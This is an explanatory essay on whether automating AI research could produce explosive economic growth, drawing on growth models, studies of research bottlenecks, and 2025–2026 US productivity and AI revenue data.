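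Even a large upward correction to efficiency growth might not be enough for AI research to accelerate by itself. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for labs, efficiency grows about threefold a year and combined research inputs grow slightly faster, so the returns are about 0.96. Efficiency growth of tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would raise the returns to 2, still below the 3 required if computing supplies two-thirds of research effort and the elasticity is one.

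Published forecasts cover different outcomes. In a 2025 survey by METR, experts put the chance that growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029 at 20%, and forecasters with strong records put it at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* tentatively extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that trend holds, AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

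Clark's forecast and the extended trend address when AI could do the research, not the returns to it. Test tasks are also better defined than real research, so the trend may overstate how much work labs can delegate to AI. Measured progress in coding and research decisions makes full automation of AI research within a few years plausible, but the estimates of returns are compatible with both sustained acceleration and a burst that fades after a few doublings.

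## How automated AI research could speed up the rest of the economy

AI research could accelerate for years without changing hospitals, farms and building sites much. The rest of the economy speeds up only if it uses the results, and it can in turn speed up AI research by supplying better chips and more money. The cotton industry had little of this feedback, because a better spinning machine did not help anyone design the next one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a growth model of these links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to find out how much work AI would have to take over before growth explodes.

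### Four sectors and two feedback loops

The model has four sectors. Software research improves AI programs, chip research improves the chips they run on, and general research improves technology everywhere else. Final output produces the goods and services that people buy. AI does some fraction of the tasks in each sector and people do the rest. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are, and how efficiently the software uses them.

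In the first loop, which is technological, research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. If chip quality doubles, the same number of chips can run twice as many AI workers to research software, the next chips, and new materials or medicines. Economists call such a set of links an innovation network.

In the second, economic loop, AI workers and better technology raise output, a richer economy spends more on chips, and more chips run more AI workers. The ordinary economy already has a weak version of this loop, because higher output pays for more machines and buildings. But when the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so growth slows. AI removes part of that limit by letting the economy invest in labour as well.

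### How much automation the model requires

Growth becomes explosive in the calibrated model if

f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A + f_Y > 1

Each *f* is the fraction of a sector's tasks that AI has taken over, where S stands for software research, H for hardware (chip) research, A for general research and Y for final output.

The weights come from following a 1% rise in AI labour through the four sectors:

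- **Software research.** Effort rises by f_S per cent. The model sets the returns to software research at about one, so software quality also ends up f_S per cent higher.
- **Chip research.** The returns are about five. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group in Washington, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. That is about four doublings of research effort, during which the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times.
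- **General research.** The returns are only about a third. Better technology also leads firms to build more machines, and with labour earning about 60% of income, this raises the weight to 0.32 ÷ 0.6, or 0.53.
- **Final output.** Output rises by f_Y per cent once firms have added machines and buildings to match, and the economy buys f_Y per cent more chips.

Together these effects raise AI labour again, so the sum plays the same part as F in Jones and Tonetti's model.

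Complete automation of software research alone gives a sum of exactly one, which reaches the threshold but does not exceed it. Adding 5% automation in the other three sectors raises the sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33. The table lists the main cases and how long the simulations take to reach a singularity, where output in the model becomes infinite.

| Tasks done by AI | Sum | Time to singularity |
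|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | none, and output growth does not change |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All software research, 5% in every other sector | 1.33 | about 6 years |

In the first row, which is the closest to a pure "software explosion", software improves rapidly but nobody outside software research uses it, so output grows as before. In the last row, three-quarters of the extra 0.33 comes from chip research. The six-year date therefore depends heavily on AI doing a small part of the work of designing and making chips.

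The sum shows whether growth explodes but not how soon. Automating 20% of every sector gives a higher sum than the last row but takes three years longer, probably because software improves much faster than anything else at the start. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that output may take many decades to diverge when the sum is close to the threshold.

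Growth rises more steeply as more tasks are automated. Automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles long-run growth, and automating about 13% makes it explosive. At 8%, each 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further 0.60% rise in the next round, so an initial 1% rise eventually becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 2.5%. At 12%, the further rise is 0.90%, and the total is about 10%.

The weights are uncertain, and the one for chips matters most. Setting it at five means assuming that the chip industry's progress came from its own research, but some of it surely came from advances in physics, optics and materials that other people paid for. If the true weight were two, the threshold for uniform automation would rise from 13% to 22%, and the sum in the six-year case would fall to 1.18. That case also fails if the returns to software research are below about 0.67. The central estimates in the previous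 section are all higher, but a shortage of computing for experiments could reduce the effective returns.

### How fast automation must spread to outrun the weak links

The baseline model has no weak links because it sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, which keeps AI's share of the value produced constant however abundant AI becomes. Suppose AI does tasks that earn 20% of income and AI labour then grows a thousandfold. At an elasticity of one, output quadruples. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by at most about 10%, even if AI does its tasks for free. A threshold of 13% is therefore weak evidence about an economy where people still do the other 87% of the work and that work is essential.

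Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter. Their reply is that AI keeps taking over new tasks, and if it does so fast enough, growth can still explode. The task model that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review shows how fast is fast enough. AI's share of the value produced holds steady when

automated tasks ÷ remaining tasks grows as fast as (AI labour ÷ human labour)^(1 − σ)

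where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of one the exponent is zero, so no further automation is needed. At 0.5, every time AI labour grows tenfold relative to human labour, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks must rise 3.2-fold. At 0.3 it must rise fivefold.

At the recent pace, AI labour grows tenfold in about a year. The world's stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a 3.3-fold rise each year. The computing needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and if the computing needed to run models falls at the same rate, each chip does three times as much work each year. The table starts with AI doing 5% of tasks and shows how far automation would have to spread for AI to keep its share of value.

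| Elasticity | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 21% | 57% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 34% | 62% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 10% | 17% | 29% | 45% |

Software research might reach the automation rate in the top row, but nursing, plumbing and haulage almost certainly won't, because American business has automated less than 2% of its remaining tasks a year since 1950. The required rate also rises as the loop speeds up and AI labour grows faster.

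The condition eventually fails if there are tasks that AI can never do. If people always do 3% of tasks, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks can't rise above 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. At an elasticity of 0.3, an economy that starts with 5% of tasks automated reaches that ceiling once AI labour has grown about 10,000-fold. After that, each further increase in AI labour lowers AI's share of value and weakens the loop. A lasting explosion therefore requires that AI can eventually do every essential task.

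### Investment and timing in the simulations

The simulated dates also depend on unrealistic investment rates. Chips have been getting about 1.6 times better each year, so a 3.3-fold annual rise in computing power requires spending to roughly double every year. Trammell and Korinek note that Americans spent about $0.5 trillion on all information-processing equipment in 2024, or 1.7% of GDP. If that spending doubled every year, it would exceed the whole of GDP within six years. Spending on AI hardware alone starts lower, so it would reach that limit a year or two later. After that, spending on chips could grow no faster than output, so the economic loop could run at close to today's pace only if output were already growing explosively.

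Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth, and they think all five must hold at once. Automated research is one. The others are fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the things AI automates, enough buyers and business investment for the extra output, and no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of that output's value.

The second simplification is that automation arrives as a single shock. AI takes over all of software research and 5% of everything else at the start, and the shares then stay fixed. Such a jump is conceivable in software research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that during 2027 AI will probably become good enough to replace a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Elsewhere the share would build up over years, which would delay the singularity.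 It would also grow past 5%, because AI can improve in the range of tasks it can do, which Tadepalli distinguishes from its efficiency at them. The single shock may therefore make the first years look too fast and the later ones too slow.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models automation year by year and presents three scenarios to 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In the middle scenario, GDP is 8% higher in 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

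### Bottlenecks inside research

The weights on chip research and general research rest on the assumption that AI can speed up those fields as smoothly as it speeds up software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones asks how far a research field can accelerate when some of its tasks stay slow. He treats research as a set of tasks that machines or people perform, and assumes a laboratory moves its budget to wherever it does the most good.

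The answer depends on how the tasks combine. At an elasticity of one, as in the baseline innovation network, the speed-up has no limit. At 0.5, which amounts to taking a harmonic average of the tasks, the largest possible speed-up has a simple form:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of research spending on tasks that AI does not improve)²

Wages take about two-thirds of American research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials the rest.

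| Work that AI does infinitely well | Spending left | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials now do | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines and materials now do | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human research tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 50% of human research tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

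AI has to do a little over half of the tasks that people do now to produce a tenfold speed-up, which Jones takes as the mark of transformative AI. Past that point, automating more tasks matters more than making AI better at each one. If people keep 40% of their tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed-up. If people keep 20%, about 10 times is enough. By the same formula, a field that spends more than about 32% of its budget on physical experiments that AI can't improve will not speed up tenfold, however intelligent its AI systems are.

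The evidence for an elasticity near 0.5 comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They found bottlenecks in every field, and their median estimate corresponds to the harmonic average. They measured how results changed with the people on a team, so the study is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also gives an example from economics. A computer can finish in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that fast.

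Even these limits describe only the initial jump. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, the pace slackens afterwards.

### Testing in software, drugs and chips

In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides innovation into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. AI is strongest at design when there are too many possibilities to search by hand, the goal is clear and data are plentiful. Drug researchers, for example, face about 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, and AI can screen billions of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, reduced years of laboratory work to seconds.

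The candidate drug then has to go through clinical trials, which take ten years or more and cost about $2 billion per drug. If finding the molecule took five years and testing it took ten, an AI that found it instantly would cut the total from fifteen years to ten. Companies would bring drugs to market 1.5 times as fast, and faster design could not improve on that. AI could also choose candidates that fail less often, so that each approved drug requires fewer trials. Regulators could make their decisions faster, but each trial would still last as long because doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover or develop side effects.

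Chips are an intermediate case. AI can now arrange the circuits on a chip in hours instead of months, but engineers must still manufacture the chip, measure how many copies work and test how long they last. These remaining steps matter a great deal for the innovation network, because chip research has five times the weight of software in the condition for explosive growth. AI designs circuits well, so it is quite believable that it could do 5% of chip research. But if the elasticity between research tasks is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on that 5% would speed up chip research by only about 11%, a single time. In the baseline model, that 5% instead yields a little more progress every time AI labour grows.

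Nearly every stage of software development is digital, so an AI system can write a program, run it, read the errors and try again thousands of times. Oettl suggests that this is why AI's abilities in software have grown so fast. Pure mathematics is similar, and Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Jones expected enormous acceleration in both software and mathematics, but much less in drug development and particle physics.

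Slow fields then hold the economy back a second time through the Baumol effect, and Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". He also points out that gains far short of a tenfold speed-up would matter. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year raises living standards about 15-fold in 150 years, while growth of 2.6% would raise them almost 50-fold.

### Why more ideas may not mean more growth

Even if AI makes new ideas easier to find, firms will develop them only if they expect it to be worthwhile. An innovator usually profits from a new product only until somebody brings out a better one. If AI helps every competitor, that happens sooner and the innovator earns less. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

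*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how automation changes the kind of research firms choose. Combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but yields bigger advances. In the model, a little automation encourages firms to try more distant combinations, because AI gives them access to unfamiliar knowledge. Beyond a certain level of automation, rivals replace each innovation so quickly that firms turn to small, safe improvements. Growth can keep rising if these improvements come often enough, or it can slow down.

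Data on scientists give some support to the worry. An analysis of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, cited by Oettl and by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics that scientists studied narrowed by about 5%. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the threefold gap is probably not all due to the tools. AlphaFold is a counterexample to the narrowing, since basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased after its release.

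A more basic objection is that falling research productivity may not be what holds growth back now. The innovation network's figures for the returns to general research come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that each new advance needs more researchers than the last. If so, adding many AI researchers would address the problem directly. But EIG reports newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth for more than four decades. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar as before, and that each idea adds about as much to a firm's growth as it used to. They attribute the slowdown to trends that affected all firms, whether or not they had new ideas.

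If Fort and colleagues are right, the returns to research are higher than the model assumes, but extra research would not remove the drag on growth. EIG suggests three causes of that drag: good ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth means fewer people start companies, and large firms use regulation and political connections to keep competitors out. The evidence on regulation is mixed. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal rules alone can't explain why American business has become less dynamic, while another study found that market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. AI could loosen some of these limits, for example by helping small firms copy leading ones, but it can't quickly enlarge the working population or change who writes regulations.

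### Automating research compared with automating production

AI could also raise growth without speeding up research at all, by doing the work of making things. Trammell and Korinek find that this route has the more reliable effect. Once machines do all the work of production, the remaining limit is natural resources such as land and minerals, which earn about 5% of income. With capital's share of income constant,

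long-run output growth = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − capital's share)

Capital now earns about a third of income, so each percentage point of total factor productivity growth supports 1.5 points of growth in output per worker. If machines replaced labour and capital's share rose to 95%, each point would support 20 points, so growth could speed up without a faster pace of invention.

Automating research alone does much less in the long run if the returns to research are about a third. Technology then improves about a third as fast as the population of researchers grows. If researchers are machines, their number also rises with output, which raises the rate from a third to a half of population growth. With a population growing at 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. The result is similar in the innovation network, where complete automation of general research contributes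 only 0.53 to a sum that has to exceed one.

Automated research could still produce a large burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world, if software were as efficient as the human brain. The chips' computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. But with returns to research of one-third, a tenfold improvement in technology takes a thousand times the research effort.

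They also give two reasons why AI research might have higher returns than human research. First, a laboratory can run many copies of its best researcher, whereas hiring more people means hiring less able ones. One study they cite estimates the returns at about 0.6 once this decline in ability is removed. Second, a single AI system can grow larger than any human brain and hold more ideas together. However, some knowledge comes only from making and using things. If research depends on information from factories, clinics and building sites, even millions of brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for the ordinary economy to produce it.

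Machines that can do any physical job are possible in principle, and faster research would bring them sooner. Trammell and Korinek therefore suggest that a burst of research that would otherwise fade could become permanent, because it might last long enough to automate production too. Automating production requires robots that work reliably outside factories, and developing them takes physical trials like those that slow the development of drugs and chips.

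## Where AI's gains appear in the economic data so far

If AI had begun to speed up work across the economy, output per hour would be rising faster than it used to. In the United States it is, modestly. Output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

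TFP figures come out once a year and currently end in 2025. Both measures in the table come from the Bureau's release *Total Factor Productivity*, which covers private business outside farming. Growth is in per cent a year.

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

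TFP has grown faster recently than in the 2010s, but no faster than in the early 2000s. The pandemic distorted growth in single years, so they are a poor guide to the trend. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows growth of 3.9% in 2021 and −1.1% in 2022. Growth averaged 1.3% in 2023–25, as high as in 2000–07, but it slowed over those three years while AI improved rapidly.

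Single quarters are even noisier. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, then 2.1% in the second and 4.9% in the third. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%. Revisions also affect the longer averages. In March 2026 the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, that raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The 0.2-point increase is about a quarter of the total improvement over the 2007–19 average.

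In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, put labour productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s and nearly 3.0% in the boom of 1995–2004. If the faster pace lasted ten years, GDP per person would end up 7% higher than otherwise. But the acceleration began several months before the release of ChatGPT, when spending on AI was still small, and it coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, but thinks AI may be contributing to it now, which becomes more plausible the longer it lasts.

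Syverson also checked whether productivity growth has risen most in the sectors that use AI most. For each sector, Syverson multiplied productivity growth by the sector's share of hours worked, and compared the result for 2019–25 with that for 2007–19. Sectors that use more AI tended to speed up more, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Retailing weakened it most, because shops became much more productive although few of them use AI. Without retailing, the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping an observation because it doesn't fit is risky. The test was unlikely to find a strong effect anyway, since half of the later period came before ChatGPT.

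### How much of the improvement comes from software

The clearest gains are in the industries that make and sell software. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, against 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's average growth since 2010 was already 7.7% a year, against 1.2% in the whole economy.

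The sector employs 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 5.5% of GDP. It therefore added about 0.75 percentage points to national growth in the latest year (0.055 × 13.7%), compared with about 0.4 points in a typical year. That increase accounts for about a third of the rise in the national rate from 1.2% to 2.2%. The rest of the economy, which uses far less AI, supplied the other two-thirds.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for software in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. Software products and software research contributed about 1.0 of the 2.0 percentage points of annual American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–17. A companion paper, *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), finds that software-producing industries make up about 6% of the nonfarm economy but account for more than 40%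 of the acceleration in TFP.

Bontadini and colleagues measure software's contribution much as Oliner and Sichel measured that of computers. They divide the economy into an upstream sector that produces software and a downstream sector that uses it. They then add the upstream TFP gains to the downstream gains from giving workers more software. As with chips, the upstream gains are inferred from falling relative prices, so the estimates depend on price indexes, and official indexes miss much of the improvement in quality.

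The results show a very uneven acceleration. One industry group makes up 6% of the economy but accounts for 40% of the TFP acceleration, so its TFP growth must have sped up about ten times as much as the average for other industries. British cotton played a similarly outsized role before 1830. But the other 94% of the American economy still supplied almost 60% of the acceleration.

Bontadini and colleagues measure software of every kind, including payroll systems, video games and online shops, because national accounts have no separate category for AI. Most of 2017–24 also came before ChatGPT. The figures therefore don't isolate AI's contribution, but they put an upper limit on what AI software could have added by 2024, and they show that a small sector can move the national average.

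As firms move to cloud subscriptions, gains from using software can look like gains from making it, so the data may exaggerate how concentrated the benefits are. When a hospital buys a program, statisticians count it as the hospital's capital, but if the hospital rents the same program by subscription, the capital appears in the software company's accounts. A few AI developers also do most of the investing, so sector averages may mainly describe them.

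Outside software, labour productivity grew by 4.4% in wholesaling and 2.9% in retailing in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). In manufacturing, output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the latest year. The Bureau also found that TFP fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023.

TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries (62%) in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). In 2025 it rose in only 7 of 19 (37%), according to Targeted News Service. The Bureau grouped industries differently in the two years, but that can't easily explain so large a drop.

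### Spending on data centres and revenue from AI

Some of the recent growth in output came from building AI, not from using it. Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). The economy could still have grown without that investment, because many of the builders, electricians and investors would have found other projects. Many of the chips are also imported, and GDP counts only domestic production.

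Investment raises output well before it raises productivity. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year with $3,000 billion of buildings and machines, which earn a third of its income. Firms then spend $10 billion on a data centre and hire unemployed people to build it. Output rises by 1% during construction, but hours worked also rise by about 1%, so output per hour stays the same. Once the data centre opens, the economy has 0.33% more capital, which raises output per hour by about 0.11% (one third of 0.33%). Servers wear out quickly and must earn more each year than an ordinary building, so the true figure might be two or three times as high, which is still far below 1%.

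TFP rises only if the data centre adds more to output than it costs to provide, for example because its customers find better ways of working. Spending also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If firms build an identical data centre the following year, investment stays at $10 billion and adds nothing further to growth.

The official figures fit this account. Extra capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 in 2024 despite the building boom. The Economist also cites research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found productivity gains were close to zero after subtracting the effect of such investment. That research predates the March revision to hours worked, which made productivity growth look stronger.

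Sales of AI services are still small relative to the economy. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd counted about $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, more than experienced forecasters had expected even by the end of the year. The two companies' revenue equals about 0.3% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion.

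AI companies' direct contribution to GDP is smaller than their revenue, because some of their customers are abroad and value added excludes what they pay other companies for chips, electricity and cloud computing. Even if all $100 billion of revenue had appeared in a single year and counted in full, it would have added only 0.3 percentage points to growth. But if revenue tripled each year, it would equal 1% of today's GDP after one year, 3% after two and 9% after three. The third year's increase would equal 6% of today's GDP, though part of it would replace spending on other products.

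Revenue also understates AI's value to its users, who pay for it only if they expect to gain more than it costs. Any large effect on national output must therefore come mainly from what customers do with AI.

### Why faster tasks have not made most firms more productive

AI's gains on individual tasks are often large. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) reviews the research up to March 2026. In trials at three companies with nearly 5,000 programmers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more code changes. At Google, AI tools cut the time programmers spent on each task by 21%. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists using AI read 44% fewer scans and found more cancers.

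Firms report much smaller gains. Imas describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of all the firms surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected a productivity gain of only 1.4% over the next three. Answers to another survey, of nearly 750 American finance chiefs, implied that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and skilled services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

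Large effects in trials and no visible effect in surveys can both be accurate, largely because workers use AI in a small share of their hours. The Economist reports that American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI makes those hours 15–30% more productive, the increase of 1.6 percentage points adds 0.24 to 0.48 points to annual productivity growth. The total gain since AI's arrival would be 0.9% to 1.7%. A manager could easily miss a gain of that size, because most firms' sales vary by more than that from year to year.

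The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that workers turn all the time they save into useful output. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still attends meetings and waits for colleagues to review the work. If writing code takes a third of the week, doubling its speed shortens the week's work by a sixth, which allows at most 20% more output. The gain is smaller if colleagues can't review the extra code faster.

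Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful. In firms that supplied chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, records showed no change in earnings or hours, and the study could rule out effects larger than 2%. Some workers had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Workers may still have become somewhat more productive, since pay and hours don't measure output.

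Adoption is uneven even inside firms that use AI. Imas cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, and only 36% of workers felt properly trained. A study of more than 12,000 European firms estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more in firms that also spent more on training, software and data.

Measurement errors can make AI's gains look larger or smaller than they are. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial was small and its tools are now old, but it gives reason to distrust estimates based on workers' own reports of time saved. One such estimate, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2025, put the total gain since ChatGPT's release at up to 1.1% to 1.3%. Counting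 output can also overstate gains, since the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 but their average quality fell. By contrast, the early phase of the J-curve makes measured productivity look worse than it is.

The newest models can do far more than those in most of these studies, but a November 2026 test shows why firms still need people to supervise them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own researchers' work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

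The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. On research tasks they tended to recycle known ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered most. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so a firm could not rely on one model to check another. An 82% score may save little time if a person has to search the whole report for the missing 18%. The test covers one small organisation with high standards, and many jobs have lower ones. But it concerns desk work, where AI should be strongest, and people still did the part that determines whether the work is usable.

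### Gradual growth or the start of an acceleration

Some of this evidence fits a gradual, concentrated path better than an approaching acceleration. National productivity growth remains below that of 1995–2004. The gains are largest in software and trade, while manufacturing has stagnated. If a general acceleration is near, AI's benefits should be spreading to more industries each year, but TFP rose in a smaller share of industries in 2025 than in 2024. Productivity growth also picked up before firms had adopted AI, which counts against AI as the main cause.

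Other patterns could be early signs of an acceleration. Output per worker in the information sector was already growing quickly, and its growth rate has almost doubled. Some of that increase comes from new servers, which raise output per worker even if methods stay the same. AI companies' revenue has exceeded forecasts. The finance chiefs in Imas's review expected AI's contribution to productivity to roughly double in 2026. Furman had doubted that AI was visible in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March after the revisions and a growing number of studies of individual firms.

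In the third quarter of 2026, output outside farming also grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not rise. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that surging productivity could explain why hiring was weak while GDP grew at a 4.3% rate. Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. We would expect this share to fall if machines were taking over work, but it has been drifting down since about 2000. Immigration policy could also explain the weak hiring. The Economist notes that tighter rules removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low. This raises average output per worker nationally without making anyone more productive.

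The building boom, the small size of AI revenue and the surveys in which firms see no effect fit both a gradual and an accelerating path for AI's contribution to growth. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026. On a gradual path, it might add the same amount every year. On an accelerating path, its contribution might double annually, to 0.6 points in 2027, 1.2 in 2028, 2.4 in 2029 and 4.8 in 2030. The two paths would differ by only 0.3 points in 2027, little more than the 0.2 points that the March figures added to the average since 2019. The gap would be 0.9 points in 2028 and 2.1 in 2029, which would be hard to mistake for an error in the data.
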